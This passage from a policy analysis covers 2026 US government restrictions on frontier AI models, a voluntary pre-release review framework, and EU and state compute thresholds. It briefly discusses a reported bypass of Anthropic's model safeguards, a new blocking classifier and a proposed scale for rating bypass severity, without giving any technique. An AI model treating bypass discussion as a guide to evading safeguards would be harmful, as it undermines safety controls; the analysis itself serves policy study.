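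Anthropic could also have read the letter narrowly, but the possible penalties made this very risky. Lutnick had listed exports, transfers and releases, and BIS's published view is that an ordinary answer from a hosted model is none of these. At the civil maximum, fines for a million answers to foreign users would have come to about $374 billion. The letter also threatened criminal penalties, and Amodei knew what officials wanted. Anthropic could object afterwards that the law was uncertain, but it could not safely keep serving foreign customers in the meantime.

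During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon had reported. The company admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. If that is right, the new classifier prevents very little harm and mainly served to satisfy officials who had not published a standard. Anthropic chose its original wide safety margin as a precaution before the launch, so the further widening during the shutdown is better evidence of over-compliance.

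The letter also gave AI companies a reason to find out their users' nationality, which BIS had told cloud providers in 2009 they did not have to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for checking nationality. A company that started collecting passport details because of the withdrawn letter would reduce its customers' privacy to meet a duty that may never return. Anthropic's announcements mention no plan to collect such data, so the checks remain a suggestion from lawyers.

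When the controls ended, Anthropic made several commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
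- It will set aside computing power and staff for joint research.

Anthropic says some of these commitments continue nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the letter does not account for all of them. The timing still matters, because the company was negotiating without knowing what would be enough. Ten days before the letter, the White House had adopted a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing, as a critic complains in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. On the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, another developer limited its own new models to selected partners at the government's request.

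Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

- **Capability gain**: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth**: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation**: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
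- **Discoverability**: how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain because weaker models could do the same work. A bypass would score high on all four measures if it greatly sped up even expert attackers, helped with many kinds of attack, worked on the first try and was already circulating online. The June proposal did not specify how to combine the four scores. It could still reduce the uncertainty Anthropic had just faced if officials agreed not to act below a certain score, but it does not bind BIS.

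Other companies used the episode in their marketing. Lawfare reports that Japan's Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American defence contractor Palantir encouraged customers to use open-weight models. Both companies stood to gain from the argument, and their statements do not show how many customers left. The statements fit the economic prediction that doubt about a rule makes products outside its scope more attractive.

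### Whether outsiders will still report bypasses

Soon after Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, Anthropic withdrew the model from every customer. Knowing this could happen again, a security expert who finds another weakness might say nothing if they rely on the model for defensive work or their employer sells access to it. Others might tell only the developer and ask it to keep the report private.

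Foreign researchers had a more direct problem because the letter barred them from using either model without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The institute would have needed a licence to continue, as would Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have been fixing the safeguards. Lutnick did not exempt these employees for Mythos 5 until two weeks later. The intrusion-software rules exempt people who report flaws so that others can fix them, but published accounts of the June 12 letter mention no similar exemption.

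Some incentives to report have probably grown. Developers now have a stronger reason to find bypasses before officials hear of them. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws to companies, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A company might also gain from reporting a competitor's weakness straight to the government. But Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant bypasses, so a researcher who reports one privately to the company may in effect be reporting it to the government too.

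There is little evidence of how researchers have responded. The HackerOne programme shows that Anthropic wants reports, but the company's announcement could not show whether researchers would send them. The 80 or more experts who asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions evidently thought the shutdown was a mistake, but signing their letter did not require them to decide whether to report a bypass. HP's withdrawal from the Tokyo hacking contest in 2015 is a useful but imperfect comparison, because the Japanese rules restricted HP's own handling of exploits, while the June directive put no legal duty on anyone who reported a weakness to Anthropic. A better test would compare the number of bypasses reported in Fable 5 before and after June 12 with the number reported in rival models that the government did not restrict.

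## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

When the Commerce Department restricted two named Anthropic models by letter in June 2026, other officials had already begun work on a general scheme for reviewing powerful models before release. The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", a category whose definition the White House has not published. Even companies briefed on the scheme reportedly cannot tell exactly which models it covers.

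### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. Much of it concerns protecting government computers from AI-assisted attacks. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to design a voluntary review framework with developers. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as covered.

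A participating developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and help them choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The limit in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

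Section 3 ends with a clause denying that it authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause gives developers limited protection because section 5 preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also bars lawsuits against the government based on the order, so Anthropic could not have relied on the clause to challenge the letter it received ten days later.

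Government testing before release predated the order. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that May. It had older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The order added a legal category, a role for the NSA and a group of favoured early users.

### A text that only participants can read

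On August 3 a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with company staff the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that, according to three people familiar with the talks, the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to companies that took part. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know. No report of its publication had appeared by early December.

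The public knows about the framework mainly from people at the August briefings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* and other reports. The table compares those accounts with the order.

| Question | Order of June 2 | Framework, by press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
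| What about open models? | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who reviews a model? | The NSA director decides whether it is covered | Officials from several agencies |
| How does the developer protect the model during review? | Confidentiality and security conditions, not spelled out | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' use |
| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen by developers and officials together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

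Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same from a person familiar with the briefing. If they are right, publishing the text would tell outsiders what insiders know but would not settle which models it covers.

Whether a model is "state of the art" also depends on what competitors have released, as did one exemption in the 2025 control on weights. Suppose a developer finishes a model in May that beats everything on the market and plans to launch it in July. If a rival releases a stronger model in June, the developer's model may no longer be state of the art, although it is still just as good at breaking into computers. The order's test measures cyber capability against a fixed threshold. A model could therefore pass one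 test and fail the other, and it is unclear from the press accounts which would prevail.

### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

The clearest change in a developer's conduct came before the framework existed, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month.

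On June 26 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. In the same announcement it objected to making such a process "the long-term default", saying this would keep the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems.

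Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given the "green light" for a general launch, and the restrictions ended with that launch on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that the company changed its plans or models during the talks. Because officials published no standard, other developers could not tell which changes had been necessary.

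This case is better evidence than most in the debate over unclear rules. OpenAI changed its planned open launch when officials asked, and cited their request while the events were still going on. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", but the setback was modest, and OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release.

It is harder to tell how officials handled later launches by other developers, because the order does not require anyone to announce a review. A company can release a model after a month of government testing, or after none, without the public knowing which. In October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. That could reflect a review, a shortage of computing power or Google's own caution. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*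 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

### Whether the scheme is licensing in practice

Critics who disagree about most technology policy agree that the framework amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, complained on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". Its author thought even the administration did not know which safeguards it would accept. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

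*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though it concedes that no single step does. It argues that the June letter showed developers what could happen to them, that OpenAI accepted limits two weeks later, and that officials then cleared OpenAI's public launch.

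The administration replies that the framework is voluntary and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. This is formally correct, and a developer that launched a model without a review would not break any known rule of the framework. Just Security argues that the White House could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. OpenAI also described its preview as voluntary, although a company that needs officials' goodwill might say so even if it were not.

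A developer deciding whether to refuse a delay also has to consider how officials might respond. In July the head of BIS reminded companies that it had other tools if they did not follow the voluntary path. OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days and Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19. If lost days were the only harm from a shutdown, refusing a 13-day delay would make sense unless the developer thought a shutdown was more than about 70% likely. But a shutdown also cuts off customers who have built products on the model, and the developer does not know how long it will last. If this makes a shutdown as bad as losing 60 days, the developer should accept the delay when it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above roughly one in five.

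On this reasoning, a voluntary scheme can control releases even if officials rarely carry out the threat, and it can leave developers with fewer protections than a real licensing system would. Judge Patel struck down the 1990s munitions licences partly because officials had no deadline and applicants had no prompt route to court. Under a voluntary scheme, officials only make requests, so developers have no refusal to appeal.

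Courts can sometimes treat a nominally voluntary request as coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of objectionable books and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. Distributors were legally free to ignore the notices, but the commission mentioned its power to recommend prosecution, and a major distributor stopped selling the books. To make a similar argument, an AI developer would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech and sue officials whose favour it needs.

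"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. It is less certain that the phrase fits the period since August, because no dispute between officials and a developer under the finished framework has become public.

### What the exclusion of open models rewards

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exclusion a day after the briefings, as did Axios, whose sources added that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models "once they've been released". That wording does not cover the period before release, when the developer of an open-weight model is the only one who has the weights, just like the developer of a closed model. It is unclear whether officials could ask to review the model during that period, and Nolan reports that companies working with open weights do not know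 whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

In principle, the exclusion gives developers an incentive to publish weights, the one kind of release that nobody can undo, but the incentive is probably too weak to sway the leading companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's hosted model would earn $100 million a month for the six months before a rival overtakes it. A 30-day review followed by two weeks with trusted partners would cut those earnings from $600 million to about $450 million. If the company published the weights instead, other firms could host the model too, and the company might earn only $180 million. It would therefore choose the review unless it expected the delay to exceed about four months.

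A company that makes little from hosted access weighs this differently. A chip maker profits when more people run models on their own machines, and a laboratory trying to catch up may care more about attracting users than about this year's sales. For either, avoiding a month's delay could settle a close decision in favour of publication. The trusted-partner stage has no deadline, and a delay with no known limit would lead more such companies to publish.

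There is little evidence so far that the exclusion has changed any release. OpenAI accepted a limited launch of GPT-5.6 and did not publish its weights, but it did so before the exclusion was known. Companies that do publish weights have had mixed reactions. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models as "government-approved", while others thought that companies behind the leaders would benefit from facing fewer obstacles. No developer has publicly given the exclusion as its reason for publishing.

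Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers published weights before the framework existed. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, because it relies on companies that want Washington's goodwill. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought leaving out open models could still give Chinese laboratories a boost.

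Hoefer's point does not explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers, who could cooperate if officials asked. Early access gives trusted partners time to repair their systems before attackers have the same model. Publishing weights gives the model to partners and attackers on the same day, and the developer cannot withdraw it if officials later find a serious danger. A voluntary review would therefore be more useful for a highly capable open model than for a hosted one. The government does have reasons to leave open models alone, including the competition they provide to the few companies that dominate closed AI and the constitutional problems of restricting publication. But those are stronger reasons against banning publication than against offering a review first.

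### What smaller laboratories face

Companies outside the process have to guess what the White House expects. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the officials' preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right asked for publication in September. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

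This is good for most of these companies, because they have nothing to submit, but it is a problem for a laboratory that expects its next model to be close to the frontier. The laboratory can ask the government whether the model is covered only after spending most of the money on training, and it cannot look up which safeguards satisfied officials in earlier cases. A large company that has been through a review knows more about this than anyone could learn from the published record, so each review adds to its advantage.

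The reported security conditions also favour large companies, because building a high-security environment with detailed access logs costs about the same whether a company has 200 employees or 10,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies that take part may face probing questions about their model's design, training data and safety tests, and that gathering this information in federal systems would create a target for hackers.

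Limits on employees' access during the review could burden developers more than any other condition, since AI companies use their newest models in their own research. The limits could also interrupt safety work if they apply to the staff who look for flaws. Officials reportedly asked for models as close as possible to public release, which shortens the interruption. But a company may then have used the model internally for months before the government sees it, and Nolan notes that earlier proposals have overlooked internal use.

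These are reasons to expect some smaller laboratories to delay a release, build less capable models or publish weights instead. The available reports contain complaints and worries but no example of a laboratory that has done any of these because of the framework. Such cases may exist but go unreported, since a small company has little to gain from announcing that it held back a model. It would also be hard to tell whether a laboratory had acted because of the framework or because it lacked money.

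### Secret tests and a public screen

Officials have good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. If they published the questions they use to measure hacking ability, a developer trying to avoid review could train its model to fail those questions while keeping the skill. A detailed list of dangerous abilities would also show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most and where US defences are weak. Such concerns may explain why, days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments of models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid growing concern that models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

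These reasons apply to the tests, but they do not explain why the public cannot know who decides, how long a review may last or whether a developer can appeal. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She points out that export rules have long combined published limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, with secret methods of assessment. She proposes a public screening rule, based on computing power or capability, that lets a developer predict before a training run ends whether officials will want to see the model. Classified tests would then determine how dangerous the model is.

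Developers can also game a public screen. Nvidia designed a chip to fall just under a published export limit, and De Mooy acknowledges that developers can arrange their training to stay below a compute threshold. This does more damage if the screen is used to judge whether a model is safe, because developers then have a reason to aim just below it. If it determines only who must submit a model for secret testing, officials can set the threshold low and accept that most of the models they examine will be harmless. Some developers would face a delay of a few weeks, but they would know about it in advance.

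Secrecy also protects the tests less well against the companies that matter most, because the order allows officials to share assessments with developers. A company that takes part repeatedly can learn roughly what the tests look for, while a newcomer cannot. Publishing a limit could also have a useful side effect. In the 1990s, companies weakened their encryption to meet a clear limit, which hurt their customers. A clear limit on attack ability might similarly lead developers to make models worse at hacking. Officials would probably welcome that, although people defending their own systems would lose some help.

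De Mooy also proposes rules for the review itself. If the review period ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. Officials would choose from a fixed list of outcomes, and developers could appeal to another authority. None of these rules would reveal test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres with security clearances assess the models and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. By De Mooy's count, roughly 100 organisations already had early access in August under criteria that nobody outside had seen.

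A public screen with secret tests is better justified than keeping everything secret, because it preserves nearly all the protection that secrecy gives. But it would not work until officials had decided what "state of the art" and "national security risk" mean.

### What could replace the framework

Under the existing export rules, BIS could list AI models under the temporary control number 0Y521. It used that number in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images, and published a technical description that exporters could compare their products with. A listing normally lasts a year, and BIS can renew it. For AI models, a listing would replace letters to single companies with a public description and could take effect quickly. But BIS would still have to show that hosted access is an export, and the listing would not restrict a dangerous model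 offered only to Americans.

The White House has preferred public pledges. In late September six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord has no enforcement mechanism. In December the White House published dates for it, including December 31 for hiring an external auditor, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Developers can read these commitments, unlike the framework, but they risk little by missing one.

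Others want Congress to write the rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in a way the public can question. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the restriction and the courts could review it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order has already created part of what a law would need, because a mandatory system depends on a government benchmark for determining when a model has become dangerous.

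Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own proposed bill on October 16, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would reverse Anthropic's position that June, when it had to stop first and argue afterwards. Officials would probably have struggled to meet the test with the evidence public at the time, since Anthropic reported that older models could find the same software flaws. The bill would also make the government go to court, as judges require when a licensing system restricts speech.

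Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. Its high bar for court action is also a problem because a model's danger may be serious but uncertain before release, and proof of imminent harm may come only when people are already misusing it. A court could still order a company to switch off a hosted model at that point, but it would be too late for an open-weight model. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

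Amodei's November plan would give the government more power. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government authority to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Unlike the August framework, the plan would put developers' duties in a public statute. "Risky" training would still need a definition, and officials would have to apply it before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

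Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The criticism has some merit because large companies can most easily pay for assessments and resident evaluators. It applies at least as well to the present framework, which a few large companies have seen but their smaller competitors have not. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump opposes robust regulation and could veto a bill.

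### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a Digg summary of a New York Times report. The companies had used their models to find weaknesses and had told the government about them. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

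On December 5 the companies issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Like the GPT-5.6 request, this one had no basis in a published rule. The companies' response is harder to attribute to the request, because careful researchers often keep a newly found weakness private until others can fix it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

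The companies had volunteered their findings before the agency reportedly asked them to stop. If reporting a weakness to the government can lead to a request to halt the work, the next company to find one has a reason to disclose less. A university cryptographer who finds a similar flaw using a publicly available model has no rule to consult on whether the NSA would object to publication, much as Daniel Bernstein had no clear answer about his paper in 1992.

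## Lines drawn by training compute in Europe and the US states

Developers briefed on the White House framework reportedly cannot tell which models count as "state of the art". Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York mostly avoided this problem by using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the withdrawn US control number 4E091 did. A developer can usually estimate training compute before training starts. If unclear categories make developers hold back, these laws should make them hold back less, and any remaining caution should concern the provisions that don't rely on numbers.

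### Where the lines are

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation that develops the model and places it on the European market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only a guide. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example of a speech-transcription model that exceeds it but does not count as general-purpose because it does one narrow job.

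The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is weaker than its compute suggests. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, if that argument fails, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a cautious provider will comply while it waits for a decision. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

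California's SB 53 sets a higher compute threshold and includes no power to designate models. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly, one with many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which National Law Review summarises as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

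According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed an earlier draft of SB 53 by dropping models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered. The Department of Technology now recommends changes once a year, and only the legislature can make them.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state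 laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| Law | Compute line | Who has the heaviest duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (presumption) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Since January 2026 |
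| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | From January 2027 |

### Counting the operations

The clarity of a compute threshold depends on how the compute is counted. The Commission's guidelines let a provider estimate training compute from its hardware or from the model's design, and they accept an estimate accurate to within 30%. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice* reports that the notification must state the estimate and the method.

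Suppose a developer trains a model for 50 days on 4,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed the chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The total would be 9.5 × 10^24, below the EU line, if they ran at 55% of full speed, and 1.04 × 10^25, above it, if they ran at 60%. A developer this close to the line could honestly report either figure.

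The laws also differ in what they count as training compute. The Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention synthetic data, so a developer that relies heavily on such data could have two totals for one model. Few developers are close enough to a threshold for this to matter. A university group that trains a model with 10^22 operations can ignore all of these questions, unlike a cryptographer under the munitions rules.

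### A fine-tuned model under the EU rules

Suppose the Texas company from the earlier example, which downloads an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2.2 × 10^25 of its own, sells the result in Europe. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is training that uses more than a third of the original compute, which here is 3 × 10^25 operations. The company used less than that, so it has no obligations as a provider.

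The company may not know the original figure. Providers must give it to the authorities on request, but it is not on the Commission's list of what they must tell companies that build on their models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the original model has systemic risk, a company that cannot be expected to know or estimate the figure uses a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Texas company has used nearly seven times that, so it becomes a provider. It also becomes one if it estimates the original training at 6 × 10^25, because it has used more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^25. The same fine-tuning can therefore lead to different legal results depending on what another company chose to disclose.

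A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data, although in this example it would probably also have to meet the duties for systemic risk. The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the developer's own later training never creates a new model. A model launched in July 2025 might therefore keep its extra two years to comply even after large updates, though how far a company could stretch this is untested.

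California counts the original training together with the fine-tuning, and the total of 1.12 × 10^26 operations makes the Texas company's model a frontier model. But a person is a frontier developer only if they used enough computing themselves to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, neither the Texas company nor the original developer did, so the law covers the model but makes nobody responsible for it.

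The amount of compute used to modify a model is also a poor guide to the modification's effect. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, but can make the model far more dangerous than a large amount of extra training on Portuguese text would.

### What counts as open source

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from three duties. They do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

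To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and may not charge for the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model. The guidelines rule out research-only licences and licences that exclude companies with many users, but they allow proportionate limits on dangerous uses. Lawyers will disagree about which limits are proportionate. The exemption does not apply to any model with systemic risk, whatever its licence.

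Meta's Llama models fail this test because their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The same weights probably counted as published under 4E091, so a developer who relied on the American meaning of an open model would misunderstand the European one.

The European exemption also gives developers less reason to publish their weights than the American one. Publishing exempts a developer from the White House review entirely, but in Europe it only reduces paperwork, and that benefit ends when training compute reaches 10^25 floating-point operations.

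### When a model reaches the European market

The duties begin when a provider first makes a model available in the EU, whether by download, through hosted access or inside an application. They can also begin when a provider uses the model only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service it offers to others. An AI company that uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its chatbot might meet this description. The Commission has not said how to distinguish essential use from convenient use, and the distinction matters more as laboratories rely on their strongest models internally.

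If an American company releases a model only in the United States and a customer builds it into software sold in Spain, the model has reached the EU market and the American company is its provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that the company can avoid this by explicitly excluding European use, in which case the customer becomes the provider. A developer can therefore pass its duties to a customer just by adding an exclusion clause.

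The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. But the Commission says it will enforce the Act according to them, so they give providers more to rely on than the June 2026 letter gave Anthropic.

### Models withheld from Europe

The best-known case was a dispute over privacy law and had little to do with compute. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would keep its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A month earlier, Ireland's privacy regulator had asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies can use personal data in this way if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the people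 concerned, and regulators have to judge that case by case.

Meta added the restriction to its Llama 3.2 terms that September. The terms gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 with the same restriction, and since every Llama 4 model was multimodal, companies based in the EU had no right to build on any of them.

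Meta's plan to release the models in Britain complicates its explanation, because Britain has nearly the same privacy law and its regulator had also asked Meta to pause. Meta may have found the British regulator more predictable. It may also have wanted to put pressure on Brussels, since it organised an open letter from companies calling for clearer European rules the same month it released Llama 3.2. The Irish regulator let the training go ahead in May 2025, a few weeks after Llama 4 appeared, so we cannot tell from the Llama releases whether an earlier answer would have changed Meta's mind. That July, Meta refused to sign the Commission's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, and again complained of legal uncertainty.

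Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences of several open-weight Hunyuan models, including one published in 2025. Tencent gives no reason in the licences. It may have wanted to avoid a provider's duties under the AI Act, but Britain has no equivalent law, so it was probably avoiding legal risk more generally.

Companies have also launched hosted services late in Europe. OpenAI released Sora, its video generator, in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU or Britain until the end of February. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, but did not offer it in most of Europe until later. OpenAI did not cite a particular law for either delay, and a company short of computing power might also launch in stages. When Apple held back its AI features from Europe in June 2024, it cited the Digital Markets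 Act, an EU competition law. It released them there the following April.

None of these companies cited a compute threshold as its reason, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all of these decisions except perhaps some of Tencent's. Europe's compute threshold therefore has little to do with the withheld releases. The clearest link is between Meta's decision and a privacy standard without a numerical threshold. This supports the view that vague rules discourage releases, though the evidence is weaker because Meta had an interest in blaming regulators. The hosted services arrived within a year, while the limits on Llama weights remained in the next generation's terms, as the theory of irreversible investment predicts.

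### Whether the number tracks the danger

The argument for compute thresholds is that they are a convenient first filter. California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can determine early and simply that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute does well on timing and simplicity. It also tracks training cost, so a high threshold spares small companies without anyone having to examine their models.

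The link between training compute and ability is weaker. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to what California counts. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to be above 10^26.

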